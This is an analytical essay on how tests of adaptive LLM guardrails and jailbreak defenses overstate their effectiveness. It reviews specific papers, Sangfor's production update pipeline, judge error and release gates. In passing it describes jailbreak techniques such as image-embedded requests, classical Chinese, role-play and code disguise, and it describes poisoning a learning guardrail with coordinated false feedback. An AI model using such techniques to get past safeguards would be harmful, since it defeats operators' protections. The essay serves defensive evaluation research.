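XSTest consists of plain questions, so this test, like the one for AdaptiveGuard, leaves out harmless requests that resemble attacks. A rule about nested role-play might also block a novelist's request for a story within a story, and a rule about requests hidden in code might block a programmer's harmless request. Hu and Hooi report that accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics questions stayed within about two points of the undefended model's, but those questions look even less like attacks than XSTest's do.

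They also state that the system withstands an attack that combines several techniques to avoid triggering the rules. This could be their most valuable test, since it would show whether rules written for single techniques extend to new combinations. But neither the main text nor the appendix describes how they built the combined attacks or gives a success rate, so the claim adds little evidence for now.

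### A memory with unknown contents

The Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard (MAAG) by Leng and colleagues stores records of the main model's internal activity on earlier prompts, instead of rules. When the model reads a new prompt, MAAG compares its internal activity with the records of the most similar attacks and harmless prompts, and gives the prompt the label of the closer group. One language model then drafts an answer, and another checks whether the draft and the label make sense. The system saves the outcome for future comparisons.

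Leng and colleagues tested the system with five open models on six attacks, using 850 prompts for each attack. They report average scores between 0.74 and 0.94 per model, but these averages appear to mix accuracy with F1. Accuracy alone averages between 70% and 93% and varies widely by attack. The system caught 92% of attacks in Zulu when it worked with one model but only 19% with two others. The abstract gives an accuracy of 98%, which is higher than the average for any of the five models.

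The main results also seem to include no harmless prompts. If a test contains only attacks and the guardrail catches a fraction *a* of them, precision is perfect and F1 equals 2*a*/(1 + *a*). Catching 92% gives an F1 of 96%, and catching 19% gives 32%. The published catch rates and F1 scores fit this formula almost exactly. A guardrail that blocked everything would therefore have come first in every comparison. Leng and colleagues ran a separate test with harmless prompts and describe the false alarms as negligible, but they give no rate in the text.

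It is unclear whether any of these scores come from data that MAAG had already learned from. Leng and colleagues don't state which attacks and harmless prompts were in its memory when the main test began, or whether the memory kept growing during the test. If the memory started with examples of the same six attacks, the scores measure performance on known attack families. If it started empty, the scores are averages over the stream of prompts, and they depend on the choice to use 850 prompts per attack.

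The same problem affects the experiment meant to show learning. Leng and colleagues let the system update its memory over repeated rounds of attacks from three public test sets, and measured its accuracy after one, five and ten rounds. Accuracy rose when the memory could grow and stayed flat when it could not. But they don't say whether later rounds reused prompts from earlier ones. One of the three sets contains only 100 harmful prompts, so ten rounds without repeats would leave ten attacks per round from that set. If the rounds did reuse prompts, the rise may show only that the system recognizes stored prompts, which could also be done with a plain list of past attacks.

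Another experiment suggests that the memory contributes little. On Llama 2 7B, the full system caught 70% of attacks, averaged over the six types. With the comparison to memory switched off, leaving only the language models that draft and check an answer, it caught 71%. The memory helped with four attack types and hurt with two, including Base64, where accuracy was 88% without it and 60% with it. With the memory alone, the system caught 50% overall and none of the Base64 attacks. Leng and colleagues say that removing the memory comparison caused a drop across the board, but their figures don't support that.

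### Freezing the guardrail before the test

Some researchers avoid these ambiguities by letting the defense learn first, then switching learning off for the test. In *ShieldLearner*, Ni, Wang and Wang (2025) did this with a system that extracts attack patterns and general principles from training examples. They tested the frozen system on well-known jailbreaks and on harder prompts they had hand-picked for their concealed intent.

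The attack success rate on the well-known jailbreaks was 0%, but the system still stopped nearly all the attacks when Ni and colleagues removed the learned patterns, the learned principles, or both. The underlying models could already recognize these jailbreaks when prompted to look for them. A test like this can't measure learning because there is almost nothing left for learning to improve. Ni and colleagues acknowledge this and call the existing jailbreak sets somewhat outdated.

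The harder set, with 483 attacks and 210 harmless prompts, left more room for improvement. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the system reduced the attack success rate from 84.5% to 11.8%. The false positive rate also fell, from 18.1% to 11.6%, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more of everything. However, the 100 training examples for the principles and the hard test prompts came partly from the same two public collections, and Ni and colleagues chose both by looking for concealed intent. They don't report removing test prompts that resembled the training examples. The result is best read as performance on new prompts similar in kind to the training examples.

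As the number of examples used to learn the principles rose from 10 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 14.3% with GPT-4o, and from 58.9% to 26.7% with the older GPT-3.5. But with GPT-3.5 the false positive rate also rose, from 20.5% to 30.5%, so part of the gain in security probably came from flagging all prompts more readily. The test of AdaptiveGuard could not have detected such an effect, because it included no harmless prompts that resembled the attacks.

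Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept training and testing further apart in *EvoDefense*. In their defense, a classifier decides whether a request is unsafe. If the request is unsafe, a second model, the guard, writes instructions for the main model covering the request's purpose, its risky parts and how to respond. A scoring model then rates the answer for safety. During training, the guard learns to prefer instructions that led to safer answers.

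Li and colleagues trained the defense on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, using two attack methods against one model. They then froze the classifier and the guard, cut off access to the examples stored during training, and tested the defense on 320 other requests with five attack methods and seven models. The main scores therefore come from requests the defense had not learned from, and three of the five attack methods were also new to it.

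With the defense, the two familiar attack methods succeeded 2.5% and 4.4% of the time on the model used in training, compared with 59.1% and 39.7% without it. The three new methods succeeded 0.6%, 6.9% and 8.1% of the time, compared with 50.9%, 44.7% and 41.9% without it. The defense clearly also worked against the new methods, although two of the three succeeded somewhat more often than the familiar ones.

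Because the defense was frozen, these scores don't show how quickly it could learn a new attack. To address this, Li and colleagues gave the defense extra training on one of the new methods, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works, and tested it again. On Gemini 3 Flash, the method's success rate fell from 10.3% at first contact to 3.1% once its family was known, or from about 33 successes out of 320 to 10. None of the other systems here has such a clear before-and-after comparison.

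A related method, which also uses a language model to rewrite prompts but was not part of the training, fell from 6.3% to 3.1%. The defense might have learned something general about rewritten prompts, or it might have become stricter overall. After the extra training, the classifier mistook about 1% of the related method's attacks for safe requests, down from 11%, but a classifier that flagged more of everything would show the same improvement. Before the extra training, the defense barely affected the quality of answers to ordinary requests on Gemini. Li and colleagues don't report that measurement for the version with the extra training, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

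## What happens when the test score decides which update ships?

Freezing a guardrail stops it from learning during a test, but its developers can still use the test score to decide whether to release it. If they publish that score, it describes a guardrail they chose partly because it scored well. A well-documented example is the guardrail that Ming and colleagues built at the security company Sangfor, a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that screens customers' live traffic. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and the automated system produced updates that met its release rule for 14 of them.

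### From a missed attack to a new version

A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail fails to catch a new jailbreak technique or a new kind of harmful content. They learn of new techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They learn of new kinds of content mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling advice getting through. The staff write a description of the threat and attach at least 30 examples.

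Language models then write roughly 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmful. For a jailbreak technique, the models infer rewriting rules from the examples and apply these rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. For a new kind of content, they imitate the examples and also write harmless prompts on the same subject. One harmful prompt advises turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas, while its harmless counterpart advises opening the windows and leaving.

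To filter these prompts, the system next has the current guardrail judge each one eight times. A prompt counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 80% or lower. The system keeps every hard prompt but only some of the easy ones, taking more easy prompts from whichever label, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles better.

On two threats, filtering gave about the same F1 as training on the full batch, while using roughly a third to almost half fewer new prompts. F1 on gambling was 98.6% with filtering and 97.3% with the full batch, and on role-play it was 98.4% and 98.5%. Keeping only the hard prompts did worse, with an F1 of 90.1% on gambling. Its published F1 on role-play is 89.4%, but the error rates beside that figure imply about 94%, so the drop was probably smaller than the published figure suggests.

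The system then trains a new version on everything it has kept from this and earlier rounds. It starts from the original language model each time, so a failed update leaves nothing behind. A typical round takes about 16 hours, including two hours of human work. The F1 score of the new version determines what happens next:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates more training data and tries again.
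- If F1 is at least 95% and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points since the previous version, the new version ships.
- Otherwise, the system tries to repair the new version with reinforcement learning, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, and then scores it again.

A threat that fails twice goes to the staff. This happened with one of the 15, an attack written in a language with little training text.

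### Do the same prompts decide the release and produce the published score?

The published scores probably come from the same tests that decided which updates shipped, although Ming and colleagues don't say so. They describe one test set for each threat and no separate set for release decisions, and they compare the published scores directly with the release threshold. For example, the update for attacks in classical Chinese first scored 92.65%. Repair raised the score to 96.65%, which they describe as above the threshold, and the same 96.65% appears in their main results.

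The published scores also match every decision for the six threats reported in detail. The two updates that first scored between 90% and 95% went to repair, the other four scored above 95% without it, and no version that shipped had lost more than a point on any earlier threat. But a separate set used for release decisions would produce the same pattern if its scores were similar, so the overlap is still an inference.

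If the inference is right, the problem is selection, since the test prompts stayed out of the training data. The run that Yang and colleagues stopped once the test score reached 95% has a similar problem. Any threat that passed Sangfor's rule would have a published score of at least 95%, regardless of how well the guardrail would do on fresh prompts. The six published scores do not include one for the threat that failed.

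### The scores before and after each update

For each of the six threats, the table shows F1 for the last version of the guardrail before it trained on that threat and the first version after. The final column shows the F1 a guardrail would get by blocking everything, calculated from the number of prompts in each set.

| Threat | Before | After | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 69.8% |
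| False territorial claims | 24.6% | 99.0% | 69.4% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0% | 99.2% | 82.1% |
| Gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 64.2% |
| Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 79.7% |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7% | 97.0% | 62.4% |
| **Average** | **63.9%** | **98.1%** | **71.3%** |

The average rose by 34 points, from a starting level below what blocking everything would achieve. For role-play, nearly all the improvement over the original version came from a drop in the false positive rate from 67% to 1.7%, while the share of attacks caught barely changed. For gambling, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

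The starting average is low partly because of how the threats were chosen. A round begins only when a threat gets past the guardrail, so threats it would have blocked are left out of the table. The 64% is therefore not an estimate of how the guardrail would do on a typical new threat.

The choice of prompts within each threat can have a similar effect. Suppose two guardrails each catch 80% of attacks but make unrelated mistakes. On a test set of the first one's misses, the first would score 0% and the second 80%, although neither is better. According to Ming and colleagues, the test sets contain attacks that the guardrail let through and harmless traffic that it wrongly flagged. The prompts can't all be such mistakes, because the starting scores would then be zero, but many of them may be.

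Another of their experiments helps check this. They trained three other language models on the same original data, without the six threats. These models averaged 57.5% on the test sets, compared with 58.3% for the original production guardrail. They should have done much better if the test sets mostly captured quirks of the production guardrail. The exception is classical Chinese, where the other three scored between 88% and 90% and the production guardrail scored 73%. Measured from their scores, the gain on that threat would be about 7 points instead of 24. On most of the other threats, the low scores seem to reflect weaknesses that all four models shared.

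The "before" scores also give a rough idea of how well the guardrail handles threats it has not yet trained on. For five of the threats, the guardrail trained on others first. Its average F1 on these five rose about 7 points, from 55.4% with the original version to 62.1% just before their own rounds. Training on the five threats themselves then added 36 points, so learning from earlier threats seems to have helped only a little with new ones.

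Repair may have made one new threat harder to catch. In the role-play round, it raised F1 by 1.4 to 5 points on all five threats the guardrail had trained on. But F1 fell from 73.2% to 68.7% on mathematical notation, which the guardrail had not yet trained on. The drop may be chance, since repair in the classical Chinese round raised F1 by 2 points on dangerous safety advice, another threat the guardrail had not yet trained on. The release rule could not detect such a loss, because it covers only threats already in the training data.

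### Evidence from separately built attack sets

Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on attacks from published research, one set for each jailbreak technique. They reproduced two of the attacks themselves and took the third set, DeepInception, from its creators' released data. These sets contain only attacks, so the share that the guardrail caught follows from F1:

| Technique | Attack set | Caught before training on the technique | Caught after | F1 of the final version |
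|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | CC-BOS | 60% | 89% | 94.03% |
| Role-play | DeepInception | 80% | 96% | 97.08% |
| Mathematical notation | LogicBreak | 63% | 86% | 92.36% |

Nothing in the release rule refers to these sets, and their attacks did not come from Sangfor's traffic, so the gains on them are good evidence that much of the improvement is real. The guardrail is also unlikely to have simply become stricter, because its average F1 on six general safety benchmarks rose slightly, from 85.3% to 86.8%.

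The classical Chinese result is the most convincing of the three. The best fixed guardrail in the comparison scored 79.4% on CC-BOS, well below Sangfor's 94.03%. DeepInception is much easier, as Qwen3Guard, a fixed guardrail with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 97.8% on it. A larger version of Qwen3Guard scored 91.4% on LogicBreak, close to Sangfor's 92.36%.

All three sets use techniques that the guardrail had trained on, so they can't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The three new kinds of harmful content also have no outside test, because no public benchmark existed for them. The average gain was 47 points for these and 21 for the three jailbreak techniques, so the largest gains have no independent check.

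### Why a passing score overstates the truth

A test score is the guardrail's true accuracy plus luck in which prompts the test contains. A pass mark removes more of the unlucky candidate updates than the lucky ones, so the luck no longer averages to zero among those that pass.

Suppose a guardrail has a true accuracy of 93%, and the rule is to ship it if it gets at least 95% of 200 prompts right. (Accuracy makes the calculation simpler than F1, but the same thing happens with either.) The guardrail will make 14 mistakes on average, and it passes if it makes 10 or fewer. With independent prompts, the chance of that is

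P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 10 ≈ 17%

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts the guardrail gets wrong.

If the developers try three such candidates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.834³, or about 42%. If they test all three on the same 200 prompts, the chance would usually be between 17% and 42%, because prompts that happen to be easy for one candidate are probably easy for the others too.

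When a 93% guardrail passes, its test score averages 95.6%. It would average 93% on fresh prompts, so the passing score is inflated by 2.6 points on average.

A guardrail is less likely to pass by luck when the test has more prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the same guardrail would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. Sangfor's six test sets range from 184 to 3,829 prompts. The narrowest pass was 96.65% on a set of 1,937, and the F1 of 99.2% on the smallest set corresponds to two mistakes in 184. Passing by luck can therefore explain very little of the 34-point gain. Luck could matter more if many of the prompts are near-copies of each other, because the sets would then contain fewer independent tests than prompts.

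A company responding to a new attack may have only a few dozen confirmed examples, and choosing updates by their scores on so few can do much more damage. Hu and Tang (2026) measured this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of questions, which stayed the same throughout. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other questions not used for selection.

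In four preregistered settings, the final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. The score could also rise without any real improvement. In runs that started from instructions that already worked well, the 16-question score rose by an average of 12.5 points on one task while true accuracy fell by 2.2, and by 14.1 points on another while true accuracy did not change. These models were not guardrails, and they went through many more rounds of selection than one Sangfor update does, so the effects may differ in size there.

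Hu and Tang also scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that had never influenced a choice. This removed the average inflation in the reported gain, but single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. Measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred such questions.

### Why a release gate is still useful

An inflated score can still separate good candidates from bad ones. Suppose half of all candidates have a true accuracy of 93% and half 97%, and a candidate again needs to score at least 95% on 200 prompts to ship. About 96% of the better candidates pass, and so do 17% of the worse ones. Those that pass have an average true accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 95% if every candidate shipped. Their average score is 96.9%, so the inflation is only half a point. It is small here because most of the candidates that pass have a true accuracy of 97%.

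Experiments also suggest that a gate can prevent harmful updates. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) tested small language models while another model repeatedly edited their instructions. One available edit was a large improvement, and most of the others were noise. A rule that accepted any edit with a higher score on the same 40 questions accepted about three edits per run. Between 30% and 42% of these brought no improvement on 120 separate questions, and some made the model worse.

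A stricter rule accepted only the genuine improvement. It compares the old and new versions on the same questions and keeps a running total that starts at 1. It multiplies the total by 1.5 when only the new version gets a question right and halves it when only the old version does. The rule accepts the new version if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight questions that only the new version gets right. With fresh questions, a new version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

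Stricter acceptance rules can also reject real improvements. Hu and Tang compared several rules over complete runs, and none reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Using one standard significance test lost 7 to 12 points of true improvement on a question-sorting task. How strict the rule should be depends on how many of the proposed changes are good and how large the test is.

A gate that checks only F1 can also pass a guardrail that blocks many harmless prompts. A guardrail that caught every attack in Sangfor's role-play test could wrongly block about 20% of the harmless prompts and still have an F1 of 95%. Across the six tests, the corresponding limit ranges from about 9% to 23%. Sangfor's actual false positive rates on role-play and gambling were below 2%, but the rule did not require rates that low. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference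 talk abstract, describes a gate that ships a retrained guardrail only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a set limit.

A limit on how much each update may lose also lets losses accumulate if it compares the update only with the previous version. Under Sangfor's rule, an earlier threat could lose 5 points in every round, so five rounds could take classical Chinese from 96.65% to 71.65% without breaking the limit. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this kind of decline "bio-creep". They simulated a classifier whose proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity (recall) and lowering specificity (the share of negatives it correctly clears). Each update lowered one by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. A gate that allowed a 5-point loss against the latest approved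 version let both decline substantially, even though it tested updates on newly collected data.

Comparing each update with every previously approved version controlled the decline but slowed the approval of good updates. In a simulation where updates brought rapid improvement, one gate of this kind ended with a classifier about 4 points worse than the one from a gate that compared updates only with the latest version. Sangfor's guardrail has shown no such decline so far. Its score on an earlier threat fell by at most 0.8 points from one shipped version to the next, and its score on classical Chinese was 96.24% after six rounds, probably because every version trains on the data from all earlier ones.

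Uber's *Persona Guardrail* keeps the examples that prompt an update separate from those used to approve it. A candidate update must meet set thresholds on three held-out pools, one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and difficult cases, and one of samples of live traffic. It then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, so that staff can examine where its decisions differ from the current version's before a limited release.

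Uber's researchers tested this separation by revising the guardrail's list of permitted requests using its errors on one half of a benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 92.4% to 96.0%. Earlier, when they revised the list and scored it on the same examples, accuracy had risen from 93.2% to 95.9%, so reusing the examples once did not noticeably exaggerate the gain. But if the same held-out pools are used to score every later candidate, the pass mark will again favor candidates that score well by luck, and the scores of approved updates will still tend to be too high.

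## What may the defense be told during the test?

A test also inflates a defense's score when it gives the defense information it would lack in real use. In tests, an adaptive guardrail often receives the correct label for each mistake immediately, is told when a new attack family begins, and sees no harmless traffic. However, the most detailed measurement of this kind of error comes from tests of defenses that don't learn, which were allowed to read text they would lack in real use.

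### Who refused the request?

Most published scores combine the guardrail's blocks with the model's own refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. When the guardrail blocks a prompt, it sends a fixed refusal message and the model never sees the prompt. The paper therefore counts blocks by searching for that exact message, and uses a language model to count refusals among the other answers.

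WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, was placed in front of two open models that accept text and images. The test used 100 harmful prompts for each combination of model and prompt format.

| What WildGuard read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
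| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can produce the first result by putting the request in an image, which WildGuard never receives. WildGuard blocked all 100 of the same plain requests when they arrived as text.

WildGuard was tested on requests disguised as code-completion tasks or rewritten in formal logic. Compared with having no guardrail, it lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. The larger reduction can't happen in real use, because a guardrail that could read the plain request would already have defeated the disguise.

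The share of refusals that come from a guardrail doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. For plain requests sent as text, WildGuard produced every refusal on both models. But one model would have answered only 5% of those requests without it, so WildGuard lowered attack success by 5 points on that model, compared with 45 points on the other.

### A benefit that fell from 63 points to 3

Zhang and colleagues found the largest change in a different defense, ECSO, which has no separate classifier. ECSO prompts the model to check whether its first answer was harmful. If the model labels the answer harmful, the model describes the attached image in words, then writes a new answer from that description and the user's request. These steps run only when the prompt includes an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated one.

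With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and requests hidden in code, attack success fell from 68% to 5% when ECSO's checks could read the plain request. When the checks read what the attacker had sent, it fell by 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The researchers had collected the two results on different days. When they repeated the comparison within one collection, checks that read what the attacker had sent reduced attack success by 11 points, which was still not statistically significant.

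They tested seven combinations of model and attack, with and without showing the defense the plain request. Showing it added between 18 and 60 points to the apparent benefit in six of them. In the seventh, the two results were nearly the same.

The researchers had expected the plain request to help ECSO recognize attacks. They tested this on two open models by giving the request to one step at a time. It made no significant difference in the step that judges harm, but giving it to the step that writes the new answer lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two cases where the full effect was large. In those cases, ECSO seems to have scored well mainly because the model was answering a plain request instead of the disguised one.

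The cause is how test code stores prompts. ECSO's released code has a single prompt field for all its steps, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from the plain request in the benchmark. A researcher who fills that field from the benchmark unintentionally shows the defense the plain request. Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other test programs and of a widely used benchmark, which stores the two texts side by side without marking which is which. They found no published score that this had inflated. The evidence therefore shows a risk, and their own measurements are the only demonstrated case.

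### What carries over to guardrails that learn

All these defenses were static, so their percentages don't transfer to adaptive guardrails, but the same counting method works. A tester can count guardrail blocks and model refusals in each batch of an attack stream. If attack success falls while blocks stay constant, the guardrail's learning probably isn't the reason.

The model behind the guardrail also affects what the guardrail can learn. A guardrail that learns only from harmful answers learns nothing from an attack that the model refuses, so it could learn faster in front of a model that refuses fewer attacks.

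An adaptive guardrail can also benefit from the plain request indirectly, through a judge's verdicts on which attacks succeeded. Judges often receive the plain request along with the model's answer, which is reasonable for scoring because it makes the verdicts more accurate. But if the guardrail also learns from those verdicts, it benefits from information that a deployed judge wouldn't have, and its learning will look more reliable than it would be in use.

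### Correct labels

In real use, many of a guardrail's mistakes never get labeled, partly because someone whose jailbreak worked has little reason to report it. *CorrectGuard* (2026) deals with services whose privacy rules prevent people from reading the prompts. It trains a separate model on public labeled data to estimate whether each of the guardrail's decisions was right.

Kim and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect a guardrail that learns from reports. They simulated 5 to 10 days of use, with prompts about privacy and harmful tasks for AI agents. At the end of each day, they reported every mistake to the guardrail, with a random share of the labels flipped. They then measured F1 on prompts the guardrail never learned from. The table shows the final day's results for their system, LiSA, and two rival methods they adapted to the task.

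| Method | What it stores | All labels correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Synapse | Individual cases | 89.1% | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ReasoningBank | General rules | 93.6% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| LiSA | General rules that need repeated support, plus narrow local rules | 96.2% | 93.3% | 91.7% |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, ReasoningBank lost two thirds of its gain from learning, because one wrong label can become a rule that affects many later decisions. It also fell slightly behind Synapse, which it had beaten by 4.5 points with perfect labels. Testing with perfect labels can therefore overstate the gain from learning and make the wrong method look best.

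Even the noisy version of this test favored the guardrail, which received a report of every mistake, with only random errors in the reports. Kim and colleagues note that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong.

Missing labels distort the operator's own score too. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the score is merely out of date if the arrival of a label is unrelated to both the system's decision and the correct answer, but is otherwise biased. Guardrail scores are usually biased. When a guardrail blocks a harmless prompt, the user may leave without complaining, so the error goes unlabeled and the measured false positive rate is too low.

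### Immediate feedback

Test-then-train evaluation assumes that labels are available immediately, which *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) calls a strong assumption. The paper's alternative is to score the prediction made when an item arrives, then hold the item in a queue so that the system can't learn from it until its label is due.

Even a short delay in receiving labels can lower a model's accuracy. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on streams whose content changed over time. On one stream, accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels and 11.7% when labels arrived 100 steps late. A delay of 10 steps caused about half of that loss. The size of the effect varied across the four datasets, none of which contained attacks.

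If staff must confirm a threat before the guardrail is updated, as in the system of Ming and colleagues, attackers may abandon a technique before the update is ready. Learning then gives no protection against those attacks, although a test with instant feedback would show the guardrail stopping most of them.

### Notice of a new attack family

If a test sends one attack family at a time and resets the guardrail between families, the guardrail doesn't have to detect when a new family begins. A crude rule is also enough, because every attack since the last reset has used the same technique.

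Deployed guardrails have to detect the change themselves, among many kinds of traffic. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, points out that coded or targeted abuse can increase while the text as a whole barely changes. Its system therefore combines a monitor of overall traffic with others that look for shifts in harmful content and for harmful comments it has probably missed. An alarm based on the error rate isn't enough by itself, because it reacts only to errors that somebody has labeled.

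Advance notice usually makes a guardrail look better than it is. But the reset that comes with it can make the guardrail look worse than it is, if it erases rules learned from earlier attack families that would have helped with the new one.

### A stream without harmless traffic

A test without harmless prompts favors guardrails that block too readily. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked all 100 plain harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. But WildGuard also blocked 78 of 100 harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, compared with 10 for Llama Guard 3. On ordinary harmless prompts, the figures were 13 for WildGuard and 1 for Llama Guard 3. A test of attacks alone would rank WildGuard first, although many operators would prefer Llama Guard 3.

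Harmless traffic also changes what an adaptive guardrail learns. AdaptiveGuard learned only from a stream of attacks. On everyday traffic similar to its training data, its detector should flag about one harmless prompt in 100. With one attack for every 1,000 harmless prompts, about 10 of every 11 flagged prompts would be harmless, even if the detector caught every attack. A guardrail that learned to block whatever the detector flagged would then mostly learn to block harmless prompts.

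### The judge that teaches and the judge that scores

A language model often judges which attacks succeeded, and the adaptive guardrail learns from those judgments. If the same model also scores the guardrail, some of its mistakes go undetected. When it wrongly labels a harmful answer safe, the guardrail learns nothing from the attack, and the score doesn't count the attack as a success.

Judges make many mistakes on answers to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people labeled 6,642 answers that one judge had marked as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Judges are probably more accurate on a typical test, because this sample left out the answers the first judge had passed, most of which would be obvious refusals.

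A judge's errors can also run mainly in one direction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge labeled 1,148 answers, counting 212 refusals as compliance and making the reverse mistake only 10 times. Average vulnerability was 48% according to the judge and 30% according to human labels. If a guardrail learned to block exactly the prompts whose answers this judge called harmful, the improvement would be 48 points according to the judge but about 30 according to human labels.

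Hu and Hooi used different models for learning and scoring, so the two judges were not identical. This may also reduce a subtler bias, in which a judge favors models trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by large ones, then had the large models judge the results. The judges clearly showed this bias in four of six comparisons. The study used general questions, but a guardrail trained on examples from one model could gain a similar advantage if that model also scored it.

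A different model can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

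For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. By the same formula, a learning judge and a scoring judge with that correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

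Neither panel judged jailbreaks, so the correlation may differ for them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) did compare safety judges and found only moderate agreement between them, so a second judge can catch some of the first one's errors. A gain that disappears under the second judge is suspect, but even a gain that appears under both is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be.

Two judges may also share a rubric, the written definition of what counts as harmful. Human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Two judges who applied that rule perfectly would agree on every answer, but the score would still overstate how often attackers get usable instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made errors in the same places. Its data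 could not show whether the cause was shared training, conventions that the rubric left unstated, or something else. Checking a sample against human labels can reveal errors that all the judges share, provided that the labelers use the same definition of harm as the claim being tested.

### Wrong and malicious feedback

Feedback that wrongly labels a blocked attack as harmless may lead a learning guardrail to let similar attacks through, and feedback that labels a harmless prompt as an attack may lead it to block legitimate users. Anyone who can submit feedback could cause either error on purpose. Zhang and colleagues note that blocking legitimate users is also a security problem, because someone who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make the system refuse ordinary requests.

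LiSA's main protection is to wait for more evidence. At its default setting, a general rule takes effect only after about five reports support it and none contradict it. If each report had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, five reports would all be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But one person with five accounts could send five matching false reports. Kim and colleagues tested only random, independent errors, so their results don't show how well the threshold would work against coordinated false reports.

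## How far can repeated use of one test set mislead, in theory?

Even when test results are correct, a test set becomes less trustworthy each time they influence what developers test next. Adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and computer science, studies how large the resulting errors can get. In its basic model, one party holds a sample of n items drawn at random from a population. An analyst asks k questions about the population, and the holder answers them from the sample. The analysis is adaptive if later questions depend on earlier answers. For a guardrail, the sample is the test set, and a typical question is what share of all prompts a certain version would classify correctly.

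### Questions chosen in advance

If the analyst writes down all k questions before seeing any answers, even a small sample can support a great many of them. For one question, the chance that the measured share is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k questions, the chance that at least one answer is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within this distance of the truth:

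√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 test items and δ set at 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one question, 6.4 for 100 questions and 8.0 for 10,000. Ignoring constants, the margin for k questions and n test items is √(log k / n), so it grows very slowly as questions are added.

This also applies to a developer who trains 100 versions of a guardrail without using the test set, scores them all on it and publishes the best score. That score will tend to be too high, but probably by no more than about 6 points.

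### How coin flips can score 60%

Adaptive questions can do much more damage. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook, describe a standard construction that produces a good score from classifiers that know nothing. A slightly stronger version works as follows on a test of 1,000 prompts:

1. Make 100 classifiers that label prompts at random. Each one could scramble the text of a prompt into a number and answer "harmful" if the number is odd. It always gives the same prompt the same label, but the label has nothing to do with harm.
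2. Score all 100 on the test, and reverse every answer of any classifier that scores below 50%.
3. Combine the 100 classifiers into one that gives each prompt the label that most of them choose.

The combined classifier scores about 60% on the test, but its true accuracy is 50% because every vote is still a coin flip on a new prompt.

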